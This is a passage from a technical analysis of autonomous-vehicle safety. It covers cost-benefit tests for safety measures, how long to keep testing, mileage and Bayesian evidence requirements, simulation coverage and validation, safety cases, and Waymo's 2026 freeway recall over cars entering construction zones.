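The third row credits the cleaning system only with crashes that grip control has not already prevented, which excludes most of the crashes they share. The last row follows the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013), which called for repeating the analysis with a low value of a statistical life of $5.2 million and a high one of $12.9 million, around a central value of $9.1 million. Scaling all the harm by the ratio of the low value to the central one makes grip control fail too, with a benefit of $2.4 million against a cost of $3 million, while road exclusion still passes. With the high ratio, flood detection still falls just short, with a benefit of $5.7 million against a cost of $6 million.

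The choice between detection and exclusion is much less sensitive to errors in the estimates. If floods were twice as common as the engineers estimated, detection would avert $8 million of harm and would clearly be better than doing nothing. But it would still cost the operator $8 million in total, including remaining harm, against $3.5 million for exclusion. If the exclusion removed only 40 percent of the flood harm, because the unforecast floods were the most dangerous, the break-even mileage would fall to 100 million, still twice the planned total. The operator therefore has more reason to measure how much harm dirty sensors cause than to refine its flood rate. A developer working under ALARP or a similar standard could buy sensor cleaning without that measurement, since a disproportion factor of 1.7 would justify it even in the worst row of the table.

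### When to stop testing

Testing is also a form of design investment, and a developer can price it in a similar way. Kazu Okumoto and Amrit Goel gave the classic model in *Optimum Release Time for Software Systems Based on Reliability and Cost Criteria* (1980). Suppose the software contains about *a* defects and testers find a constant fraction *b* of the remaining ones each month. By month *T* they will have found

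m(T) = a(1 − e<sup>−bT</sup>)

Each defect costs c₁ to fix during testing and c₂, a larger amount, if it first appears in service. Testing itself costs c₃ a month. If the software will be in use until month *L*, the total cost of releasing it at *T* is

C(T) = c₁m(T) + c₂[m(L) − m(T)] + c₃T

An extra month of testing finds ab·e<sup>−bT</sup> defects and saves c₂ − c₁ on each. The developer should stop when that saving equals the cost of the month, so that

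ab·e<sup>−bT</sup> = c₃ / (c₂ − c₁)

As an invented example, suppose the rain software has 200 defects, testers find 10 percent of those remaining each month, and testing costs $1 million a month. A defect costs $20,000 to fix before release and $520,000 after it, including the harm it does. Each defect found before release saves $500,000, so the company should stop testing when testers find only two a month. That happens after 23 months, with about 20 defects left. If the company leaves out harm to other people and counts only $120,000 for a defect fixed after release, it will release after seven months with 100 defects left. Okumoto and Goel also considered a minimum reliability requirement, which can delay release further.

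The model fits ordinary software much better than rare road hazards. It assumes that testers find defects at a steadily falling rate, but for hazards in Koopman's heavy tail, the rate hardly falls and fixes barely improve safety. The formula would still show a saving for every defect found, mainly because a later release leaves the vehicles less time on the road. A developer should plot the discovery rate before using the formula, and distrust the result if the curve is flat.

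### The argument for releasing early

Okumoto and Goel's cost function has no term for the crashes that human drivers cause while a safer vehicle is still being tested. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, made those crashes central to their argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They simulated hundreds of possible futures to compare releasing automated vehicles when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the simulations, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over 30 years. Slightly safer vehicles start saving lives at once, and the experience they gain on the road makes them improve sooner.

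The conclusion depends on four assumptions. In the conditions where they operate, the vehicles must be safer than the drivers they replace. Their improvement must depend on miles driven in service. Automated trips must replace trips people would have driven, not simply add to them. The public must tolerate the crashes that still happen.

Critics have challenged most of these. Fatal crashes are so rare that a developer can seldom show before release that a vehicle is 10 percent safer, and a vehicle believed to be slightly safer may turn out to be worse. The average driver is a poor comparison for riders who would otherwise have ridden with a sober professional driver. Public tolerance can vanish after a single crash. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a San Francisco pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. California suspended Cruise's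 permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. If early release provokes a backlash that delays the technology for years, waiting could save more lives.

RAND's argument is a good reason not to demand near-perfection from automated driving as a whole, but it is much less useful to the hypothetical operator. Americans die in traffic at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so human drivers covering the fleet's 50 million miles would cause roughly 0.6 deaths. Vehicles that were 10 percent safer would prevent 0.06 of a death in five years. Even if wet, fast roads were several times as deadly, the fleet would save less than one life by starting early. It might also gain knowledge that makes larger fleets safer later, but it can collect much of that with a specialist behind the wheel. Supervised miles cost more, so the operator can treat them like any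 other design investment and compare their cost with the expected harm from learning the same things without a driver.

### Mercedes and the cost of a narrow domain

A developer can also decide that an extension is not worth having. In 2023, Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot, the first Level 3 system on sale in the United States, but it left the system out of the updated S-Class for 2026. Drive Pilot worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph. Drivers had to buy the hardware and then pay $2,500 a year, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*.

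Reports that cost and weak demand ended Mercedes' Level 3 system are broadly right. EVMagz cites the German newspaper Handelsblatt, which reported that high costs, technical complexity and limited demand made the system not worth carrying over to the next vehicles. Mercedes instead emphasised the state-by-state American rules and the system's value to customers when it spoke to WardsAuto. Bierenkoven (2026), in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*, reported in November that the company had since come to "regret" rushing Level 3, which was not what customers wanted at the time.

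Other manufacturers reached similar conclusions. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series, and its head of development said in March 2026 that demand was not yet high enough to make such systems profitable, according to S&P Global (2026). Stellantis shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025, citing cost, complex validation and limited buyer interest.

Reports differ on what Mercedes will do next. WardsAuto reported that the company was working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph, which would need fully redundant steering, braking and power. In *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*, Perez reported that Mercedes's technology chief planned to skip Level 3 and offer Level 4 sometime after 2030. Either way, Mercedes is giving up a domain too narrow to pay for its equipment and aiming for a wider one. Meanwhile, it sells a Level 2 system, which needs less backup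 hardware because the driver has to keep watching the road.

The decision rule for safety measures does not compare the cost of the domain with what customers would pay for it. Mercedes made that comparison, and the hypothetical operator should too. Its $8 million of measures and $7.85 million of residual harm come to about 32 cents for each mile driven in heavy rain on faster roads. If fares on those miles cannot cover 32 cents on top of ordinary running costs, the operator should not extend the domain. Cancelling the sensor cleaning would make the trips look profitable only because other people would bear the harm from crashes.

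## Testing whether the wider domain is safe enough

The hypothetical operator chose its safety measures using crash rates that nobody has measured. Before its vehicles carry passengers in heavy rain on faster roads, it needs evidence that those rates are about right. Common types of crash show up quickly once vehicles are on the road, but flood crashes, which account for a quarter of the expected harm, are so rare that a test programme will probably never produce one.

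### How many miles a rare crash requires

If crashes happen at random at a steady rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e<sup>−λn</sup>. After a clean record of *n* miles, an engineer can rule out any rate that would have made such a record very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means a chance below 5 percent, the highest rate that remains plausible solves

e<sup>−λn</sup> = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

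If a test of length n records no events, the 95 percent upper bound on the event rate is 3/n, because a test this long would record no events less than one time in twenty if the true rate were higher.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this reasoning to traffic deaths. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles, so showing that an automated vehicle is at least as safe takes about 275 million miles without a death. No test fleet could drive that far at the time. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, but still considered the distance too short for a separate comparison of fatal crashes.

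The hypothetical operator estimated 0.05 flood crashes per million miles. To show that the rate is no higher, its fleet would have to drive 3/0.05 = 60 million miles in the new conditions without a flood crash, which is more than the 50 million it plans to drive in five years. Even if the true rate were half the estimate, the fleet would have only a 22 percent chance of driving 60 million miles without a flood crash, and a single flood crash would raise the distance needed to about 95 million miles.

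A test fleet would take much longer. If each test car drove 5,000 miles a year in heavy rain on fast roads (an invented figure), a hundred cars would need 120 years. Driving California's minimum of 25,000 test miles without a crash shows only that the total crash rate is below 120 per million miles, and the operator's estimate is 0.95 per million.

Like the Good–Turing estimate, the formula assumes that crashes are independent. Storms violate this assumption, so the real uncertainty is larger. Road driving before release can reveal large errors in the common hazard groups, but the operator needs other evidence for floods.

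### Counting evidence from the old domain

The fleet's record in the conditions where it already drives can provide further evidence, but it may describe a different system from the one being assessed, since each software release can change how the vehicle behaves. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that road testing supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested, and that each new version needs some road testing of its own.

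A Bayesian calculation can combine road miles with what engineers already know, but it normally requires a full probability distribution for the unknown crash rate, and nobody can justify one in detail. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for much less. The assessor states a confidence θ, before road testing, that the vehicle meets an engineering goal ε, a rate well below the required rate *p*. Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the least favourable one. For a clean record, that distribution puts probability θ exactly at the goal and the remaining 1 − θ just above *p*, where an unacceptable vehicle is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. The clean miles needed for 95 percent confidence are then

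n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

For deaths, with a goal 100 times better than human drivers, a prior confidence of 90 percent cuts the 275 million miles to 69 million. With a prior confidence of 10 percent, the distance rises to 476 million. For the hypothetical fleet's flood crashes, with an invented goal of 0.005 per million miles, the formula gives:

| Confidence before road testing that the vehicle meets the goal | Clean miles needed |
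|---|---|
| 50 percent | 65 million |
| 80 percent | 35 million |
| 90 percent | 17 million |
| 94 percent | 4 million |
| 95 percent | None |

The last rows show how much the result depends on θ. An assessor who starts at 95 percent has already reached the required confidence, so no driving is necessary. A reviewer should therefore ask where θ came from and whether the developer fixed it before seeing any results. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulations, on the verification of simple safety subsystems, and on how often similarly verified systems turned out to be sound. A separate water-depth check that does not rely on the learned driving software could support a high θ for floods, but a general impression that the vehicle drives well would not be enough.

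The method is also strict when deaths occur. In an example with 43 deaths, it required 79 billion miles to support a claim that the classical method could support with 5 billion.

Zhao and colleagues extended the method to a vehicle that moves from one city to another. Suppose it has driven 69 million miles without a death in City A, which is enough to support the claim there. The assessor also has a confidence φ that City B is no more dangerous for the vehicle than City A:

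| Confidence that City B is no worse | Further clean miles needed in City B |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | None |
| 99 percent | 19 million |
| 80 percent | 170 million |

At 80 percent confidence, City B needs more miles than City A did, because the assessor has replaced a strong belief about the vehicle with a weaker one about the comparison. If φ is 1 − θ (10 percent here) or lower, the method gives the old miles no value.

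Heavy rain on fast roads falls into this last case. Few engineers would say there is even a 10 percent chance that the vehicle would crash no more often there than on dry city streets. The operator can still judge separately for each hazard whether the existing evidence applies. A computer fault is probably about as likely in the rain as in the dry, so the existing record helps to estimate how often one will occur, but dry miles provide no evidence about the risks from flood water and spray.

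Evidence transfers better between cities than between kinds of weather. Insurers pricing cover for a robotaxi service in a new city have to decide how much to rely on evidence from elsewhere, and they do this by taking a weighted average of the city's own crash rate and the average rate for all cities. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, analysed 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. The weights on each city's own record ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, and the weighted estimates predicted crashes much better than treating each city alone. To illustrate with invented rates, if a city had 4 crashes per million miles and the average were 6, a weight of 0.25 would give an estimate of 5.5.

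Jang also trained a model to measure how similar two cities are, using road layout, pedestrian activity, land use and human crash records. The model's benefit would be detectable only with about twelve cities in service. The framework treats weather separately, as the share of operating hours in rain or fog, so the method provides little information about driving on a fast road in heavy rain. In its January 2026 filing in California, Waymo called its technology "highly transferable to new environments" and said that it validates the system before starting driverless service in any new area. The city data give that claim some support, but only for moves between places with broadly similar weather and roads.

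### What the 2026 crash studies cover

Two studies published in 2026 compare Waymo's driverless vehicles with human drivers. Waymo publishes one and updates it regularly. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) wrote the other, *Rise of the machines*, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund.

Crash rates for automated vehicles and human drivers are hard to compare, mainly because companies have to report nearly every scrape to NHTSA, while people leave many crashes unreported. Waymo concentrates on crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, and raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. The IIHS researchers read the narrative of every reported incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, which led them to exclude 78 percent of the 736 incidents in their final sample.

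| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Main result | 82 percent fewer injury crashes, 95 percent fewer with serious injury or death | 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people report |
| Human comparison | Police-reported crashes in the same counties, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas |
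| Roads | Human benchmarks for surface streets only | Freeways excluded |

The IIHS rates were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Waymo's own analysis finds a larger gap, partly because it counts more serious crashes. Bias alone probably could not produce gaps this large with two such different methods, so the evidence that Waymo's vehicles crash less than people on city streets is strong. But Teoh and colleagues point out that doing better than the average human driver does not by itself make a vehicle safe.

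Neither study is evidence about heavy rain on fast roads. Waymo's January 2026 filing cited its crash comparison in support of an ODD that includes freeways and all rain, but the benchmarks are for surface streets, according to a footnote. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS comparison, none happened on a road with a limit above 45 mph and two happened on wet roads. Nobody has published the wet-road mileage needed to turn those two crashes into a rate. If 3 percent of the miles had been wet, a share invented for illustration, two crashes would be consistent with any true rate from about 0.16 to 4.8 per million miles, a range that includes the human average for all conditions.

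The results for rear-end crashes are more useful to the hypothetical operator. In the IIHS data, Waymo's vehicles ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than people did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40 percent less often, and the second difference could be due to chance. In Waymo's own figures, injury crashes at intersections fell by 96 percent, but front-to-rear injury crashes fell by only 48 percent. A robotaxi that slows down in spray while the traffic behind it does not is at risk of being hit from behind, the kind of crash it has most trouble preventing.

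A company can also compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does. This method needs no mileage data, so it covers every company that files federal crash reports, but it cannot show whether driverless vehicles crash more or less often than people. The shares can also mislead. In Waymo's comparison, front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. They make up nearly half of Waymo's own, although Waymo has far fewer of them.

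The operator needs the human crash rate in heavy rain on fast roads to show a positive risk balance, but that rate is hard to obtain. Police reports usually record wet surfaces, but mileage figures for human drivers come as annual totals. The operator could estimate human mileage in heavy rain by matching hourly traffic counts from freeway sensors to rainfall radar.

### Testing encounters instead of miles

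A flood crash requires a flooded road and a wrong response to it, and the operator can measure how often each occurs separately. Its estimate of 0.05 crashes per million miles came from five flooded dips per million miles and a 1 percent chance of driving into each. The 3/n rule works for encounters as well as miles, so 300 flooded dips without a crash would show that the chance is below 1 percent. The fleet would need to drive 60 million miles on the road to meet 300 flooded dips, but staff could complete 300 runs in 15 working days, at 20 runs a day, on a closed course with a section they can flood.

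This shortcut also requires the operator to know how often flooded dips occur. If surveyors drove 2 million miles in heavy rain and found ten flooded dips, the true frequency could be from about 2.4 to 9.2 per million miles. At the upper end, the vehicle would have to fail less often to meet the same crash rate, and the test would need about 550 clean runs. The surveyors can drive ordinary cars, and city flood reports can supply some of the data.

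The other weak point is repetition, because 300 runs through the same puddle do not test 300 different floods. If the course had only ten distinct dips and the vehicle always behaved the same way at each one, the result would justify only the claim that it fails at fewer than about 26 percent of dips. Staff have to vary the depth, lighting, road surface and approach speed, and some of the combinations should come from real floods that the designers never saw.

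Closed courses use real water and sensors but allow few runs and little traffic. Simulation can run many thousands of cases, but the results are useful only if its models are accurate. Supervised driving, with a specialist at the wheel, exposes the vehicle to real storms and drivers, but engineers can't choose the conditions it encounters. When the specialist takes over, engineers can simulate what the vehicle would have done otherwise. This lets them learn from near misses, which are much more common than crashes. Zhao and colleagues warn against basing a safety claim on a falling rate of takeovers. The rate depends partly on how cautious the specialists are, and most takeovers would not have ended in a crash.

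### Choosing scenarios and measuring coverage

Simulation engineers choose values for each parameter of a scenario, such as speed, detection range and grip. They often divide each parameter's values into bands and run one case in each band. Coverage is the share of bands, or combinations of bands, that they have tested. Even with full coverage, they can miss a crash that occurs only at values they didn't run.

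If the vehicle in the earlier example approaches the stopped car behind spray at 50 mph, it needs 74 metres to stop. Suppose it is equally likely to detect the car at any distance between 70 and 130 metres (invented figures). The engineers divide this range into three bands and simulate the middle of each, at 80, 100 and 120 metres. Every band is tested, so coverage is 100 percent, and the vehicle stops in time in all three simulations, so the predicted crash rate is zero. But the vehicle will hit the car whenever it detects it less than 74 metres away, about 6 percent of the time. With 10-metre bands, the predicted crash rate is still zero. With 5-metre bands, it is about 8 percent.

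Finer bands are cheap when only one parameter varies. With six parameters, halving the width of every band multiplies the number of runs by 64. Engineers have better options:

- Random sampling has an error that does not depend on the number of parameters. Ten thousand random runs would estimate the 6 percent to within about half a percentage point.
- If engineers already know that the vehicle crashes at 70 metres and stops at 80, they can keep testing the midpoint between the nearest crash and the nearest safe stop. Five runs locate the limit to within about 30 centimetres. This can fail with learned perception software, which may miss an object at one distance and detect it both nearer and farther away.
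- Engineers can run difficult cases more often than they occur and then weight each result by its real frequency. This suits rare crashes, which random sampling seldom produces.

The last method requires data on how often each combination occurs in real driving, and so does any accurate measure of coverage. A developer that has tested 90 percent of the combinations may have left out the 10 percent that account for most heavy-rain driving. A reviewer should ask what share of real driving the tested combinations represent, as well as what share of the combinations was tested.

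*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how much the mix of test cases affects measured accuracy, using the example of an image classifier that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94 percent accuracy, and one who reverses the numbers measures 86 percent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a customer there would experience 90.7 percent accuracy, which neither tester measured.

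Wiesbrock's remedy is to attach probabilities to the structured description of the ODD. Engineers first divide the domain into classes, such as types of weather and track. They then state how common each value of an attribute is and use simple functions to describe how one attribute depends on another. Algorithms combine these into a probability for every class. This is much less work than writing down the probability of each combination, and the engineers can check the inputs against weather records or traffic counts. Test cases drawn from the model occur in realistic proportions. The engineers should keep splitting classes until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within each class. The first band in the spray example breaks this rule because it contains both crashes and safe stops.

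The model also determines when to stop testing. Suppose the operator wants to show that the vehicle drives into fewer than 1 percent of flooded dips, and the true figure is half that. A test that requires 300 clean runs would fail this good vehicle nearly four times in five. Wiesbrock's formula gives about 3,100 cases for a test with a 5 percent chance of rejecting a good vehicle and a 5 percent chance of passing a bad one. Engineers can reuse old results if they assign each to its class and reweight it, but they have to recalculate the uncertainty.

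A system can pass overall and still fail for some people, as in the earlier example of a system whose victims were all children. In Wiesbrock's example, a train just about meets its limit on average but fails to detect dark-skinned people twice as often as the limit allows. The model lets engineers test each group separately by drawing cases only from the classes that include it.

Wiesbrock's worked example is automatic trains, which run on fixed tracks with few kinds of signals. A freeway in a storm has many more attributes and more dependencies to model, such as the link between heavy rain and stopped cars.

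### Whether simulation matches the road

Running more simulations reduces sampling error but does not correct a wrong model. Suppose the simulated sensors detect a stopped car in spray from 80 metres, but the real ones detect it only from 70. At 50 mph, the simulated vehicle stops in time and the real one hits the car at about 12 mph. A million more runs would not reveal this error and would make the developer more confident in the wrong result.

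The developer has to repeat some physical tests in simulation and compare the results. It should compare the quantities that determine the outcome, such as detection distance, braking delay and deceleration, because a simulation can produce the right number of crashes if two errors cancel out. It should also choose the cases before seeing the results, and include some near the limit of the vehicle's abilities. If the simulated detection distance is 10 metres too long on average, engineers can correct the model or subtract the error. If it is sometimes 30 metres too long and sometimes right, they need to find out why before relying on the simulation.

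A match on the closed course may not hold on the road, because sprinklers make drops of a different size from those in a storm, and most tracks cannot reproduce the spray thrown up by a lorry at 65 mph. Supervised driving in real rain supplies the remaining comparison. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025), which describes Waymo's approval process, treats this as a cycle in which what happens in service eventually confirms or refutes the predictions made before release for a specific ODD.

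### From test results to a release decision

A safety case organises this evidence. It starts with a claim, such as "the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk in heavy rain on faster roads", and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence that a reviewer can inspect. For the hypothetical fleet, the claim about floods would rest on the survey of flooded dips, the closed-course runs, and an argument that the dips on the course resemble those on the road. That argument is the easiest of the three to overlook and to challenge.

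UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address, without prescribing particular tests or pass marks. ISO/TS 5083, an international technical specification from 2025, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating Level 3 and Level 4 systems. A developer who follows both may still have to decide how many flood crashes are acceptable.

Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, described Waymo's own safety case. It divides hazards into three kinds, according to Waymo (2023): those of the vehicle's architecture, those of its driving behaviour, and those of the service around it. The 2025 paper adds twelve criteria that the company uses to approve each release. Several bear directly on the extension:

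| Waymo's criterion | How the company judges a release | Example for the hypothetical fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Checks each requirement, and tracks any failure above "Very Low" risk | Sensor cleaning works behind a lorry |
| Collision avoidance | Compares the vehicle with a reference driver who is unimpaired and watching the road | Another car cuts in on a wet road |
| Predicted collision risk | Compares predicted crashes per million miles, by severity, with a human benchmark | All hazard groups together |
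| Impeded progress | Compares stops, strandings and slowing with target rates, especially near fast roads | A stop in a freeway lane |
| High severity | Examines scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how fast new ones turn up | Flood water |

The last criterion uses how often new dangerous scenarios turn up, which is close to what the Good–Turing estimate measures. Other criteria cover cybersecurity, traffic rules, and behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Some targets depend on the planned number of vehicles as well as the conditions, so approval for a pilot of 20 cars would not automatically extend to 2,000.

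The paper by Favarò and colleagues contains no numerical targets. They argue that industry and regulators should first agree on which measures to use, and that nobody can yet combine all the risks of such a complex system into one number. They rely instead on several overlapping methods, each incomplete. That is reasonable for a company deciding on a release, but it makes the paper less useful to reviewers, who can learn what Waymo checks but not what would make it refuse a release. Waymo (2025) acknowledged that the industry has no consensus on how to determine readiness.

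The hypothetical operator could set its targets in advance and apply them in the order that *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* recommends. The vehicle first has to pass tests of fixed rules, such as stopping for a school bus, and a failure ends the evaluation. If it passes, the assessors compare the estimated risk with the tolerable level.

After release, the operator can check its estimate of the total crash rate much sooner than its estimate for floods. At 0.95 crashes per million miles, it expects about five crashes in the first 5 million miles. If that estimate is right, the chance of ten or more is only about 2 percent, so ten crashes would be a good trigger for stopping to investigate. No comparable trigger works for floods, because a single flood crash would be surprising but only weak evidence that the estimated rate was wrong. The operator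 should investigate that crash to learn about the vehicle's behaviour.

### Who judges the evidence

Developers mostly assess their own vehicles, and critics object that a company with money at stake will tend to accept its own arguments. The methods above make this easy. Raising the prior confidence from 90 to 95 percent cuts the hypothetical operator's testing by 17 million miles, and a convenient choice of bands can hide a 6 percent crash risk. Waymo describes its safety case as an independent check on its approval process, but the company is responsible for both.

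Developers can reply that nobody else has the sensor logs, the simulator or the engineering knowledge needed to judge a release, and that outsiders can check the predictions afterwards. The second point is strong in the case of Waymo, which publishes its crash data and mileage for others to analyse. IIHS researchers, using their own method, also found large reductions in crashes. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". If a company's earlier predictions have held up, there is some reason to trust its next one.

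The check has two gaps. Federal rules do not require companies to report mileage, so the IIHS study had to use Waymo's own figures and could not compare any other company's rate. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage by month and location. More importantly, outsiders can check only the conditions in which vehicles have already driven, so they have no record to examine when a developer first enters heavy rain on fast roads.

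Independent testing before release could fill part of this gap. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-part assessment of Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's Mcity test track. The system demonstrated 6 of 14 driving competencies and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. The tests also uncovered previously unknown dangerous scenarios. Outsiders can therefore identify a system that is far from ready. Distinguishing a flood-crash rate of 0.05 per million miles from 0.10 is much harder, and an outside laboratory would need the same flooded course, survey and validated simulator as the developer.

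A cheaper safeguard is for the developer to give an outside assessor its prior confidence, scenario frequencies, human benchmark and pass marks before testing starts, and to explain any later change. The assessor could also hold back some scenarios, as engineers can with hazard types, so that the developer cannot tune the vehicle to the test. The safety case would still depend on the developer's judgement, but the developer could not quietly adjust its standards after seeing the results.

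## Release and withdrawal of Waymo's freeway service

A developer learns whether its safety case was right only after release, when its cars meet conditions that were rare in testing. Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025, suspended it in May 2026 and resumed it that summer. It withdrew the service again in November 2026, after California barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. The cars had kept entering lanes that road crews had closed.

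### Opening in stages

Waymo began driverless freeway trips in Phoenix in January 2024, carrying only its own employees, and later extended these rides to the Bay Area and Los Angeles. In November 2025 it opened freeway rides in those three regions to the public, starting with early-access riders. According to Jacobs, in *Waymo expands robotaxi service to freeways across San Francisco, LA, and Phoenix*, the service offered a freeway route when that was clearly faster, and Waymo had developed freeway protocols with police and state safety agencies. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo added Miami in May 2026 and Austin in September. By November its cars used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's (2026) *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

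Much of the industry had expected freeways to be easier than cities because they have no jaywalkers and no left turns across oncoming traffic, according to a Verge article quoted in Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026). Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving very easy to learn but very hard to master, according to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*. Most freeway miles are uneventful, but at freeway speed a car that misreads a situation has much less room to recover. A car that starts braking after half a second and slows at 6 m/s² needs about 16 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 85 metres from 65 mph.

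Opening in stages limits how many people a fault can hurt, but the early stages may be too small to reveal the fault. If a car wrongly enters one in 500 of the lane closures it meets (an invented rate), there is an 82 percent chance that employee rides passing 100 closures will produce no wrong entries. A public service passing 5,000 closures would average ten. A developer should therefore decide when to move to the next stage by counting encounters with each important hazard, since months of service or a high total mileage can include very few closures.

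### Thirteen entries in three days

The June 2026 recall covered 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems, which were all the ones capable of driverless freeway operation. Waymo's chronology, in the report it filed with NHTSA and amended on 2 July, makes it possible to reconstruct most of what happened:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car drives past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on a Phoenix freeway |
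| 19 April | Five more cars do the same in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until the cars handle closures better |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into freeway lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | The committee meets and restricts freeway driving again, until engineers find and address the root causes |
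| 1 June | Waymo's Safety Board asks for more information |
| 8 June | The Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs the new software on all its driverless vehicles |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway operations |

The committee quickly restricted driving in May, but in April it did not begin its review until nine days after the first entry and one day after five more. The April measures addressed only part of the problem. Better information about planned closures was a sensible response in Phoenix, where the cars had missed signs for closures that road authorities had planned in advance. In the Bay Area, however, the cars left an open lane through a row of cones.

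Elliot Slade, a Bay Area passenger, told CBS News that the car sped up during a ride through a construction zone that May, with signs, lights and police in the distance. Slade said police chased the car before it left the freeway.

Waymo said freeway operations resumed on 25 June, but *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the restart on 29 July, and Clubic also describes a gradual return in late July. Both dates can be right, because "freeway operations" can include empty cars and employee rides as well as public trips. On 25 June Waymo was still four days from finishing the software installation, so it probably started with a limited group of updated cars and readmitted the public about a month later, much as it had opened the service. A reviewer who compares entries before and after the remedy should start the second count at the right date and divide by freeway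 miles, since the cars probably drove little on freeways in July.

### When two correct responses conflict

Waymo told NHTSA that a car might enter a construction zone and drive through it at speed because the software failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo did not name the other hazards. A plausible case is a car that avoids slow or stopped traffic by moving into an adjacent lane that a crew has closed.

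An invented calculation shows how both causes can lead to the same mistake. Suppose the car can brake in its lane, with a 1 percent chance that somebody hits it from behind and an average harm of $300,000. Braking then has an expected cost of $3,000. Or it can steer through a gap in the cones:

| How the software treats the closed lane | Estimated cost of entering | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| As an ordinary empty lane, with a 0.1 percent chance of a $300,000 crash | $300 | Enter |
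| As a closed lane, with a fixed penalty of $1,000 for crossing cones | $1,300 | Enter |
| As a place where people work, with a 0.5 percent chance of a $10 million crash | $50,000 | Brake |

Better recognition alone moves the software from the first row to the second without changing the outcome, because the software must also give the closure enough weight. Waymo's software learns much of its behaviour and may never calculate such weights explicitly, but learned software can still come to give closures too little weight if its training examples contain many successful lane changes around obstacles and few closed lanes.

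A hazard list can contain both dangers and still miss the case where the responses to them conflict. One row might be "stopped vehicle ahead", with a lane change as the response, and another "closed lane", with staying out as the response. Engineers rate each row, design a measure for it and test it, usually with the rest of the road clear, and both tests pass. An analysis of malfunctions will not find the conflict either, because neither row involves a failed part.

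The two dangers also tend to occur together, because a lane closure makes traffic merge and brake abruptly and brings slow lorries and police cars.

Checking every pair of entries on a hazard list is impractical, since a list of 300 has 44,850 pairs. Engineers can pair the vehicle's responses instead. If it has six basic responses (slow down, brake hard, change lane, use the shoulder, stop, and carry on), there are only 15 pairs. For each pair that the vehicle cannot carry out together, engineers look for situations that require both responses. They then look for an earlier action that avoids the conflict, often slowing down sooner, and decide which response takes priority if the car is already too close for that action to work.

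The hypothetical fleet could also find conflicts between safety measures this way. For example, a vehicle needs to change lanes to avoid a stopped car in spray, but the next lane may have standing water, even though the measure for each hazard might already be well tested.

Waymo's school-bus recall may be an earlier example. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars stopped for buses with flashing red lights but then drove on too soon. Waymo's description of the defect also mentioned features that keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles. That suggests a conflict between waiting and clearing the way, though the connection is less explicit than in the freeway recall.

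Philip Koopman offers another explanation for the freeway entries. According to Clubic's summary of his interview with The Verge, Waymo has mishandled subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, since it moved to end-to-end software. Such software can misread a familiar object in an unusual setting. This fits the recognition failures well but is less convincing as the whole explanation, because engineers who write rules by hand can also rank two hazards in the wrong order. Waymo has not published enough about the software for outsiders to separate the causes.

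### What each part of the remedy addressed

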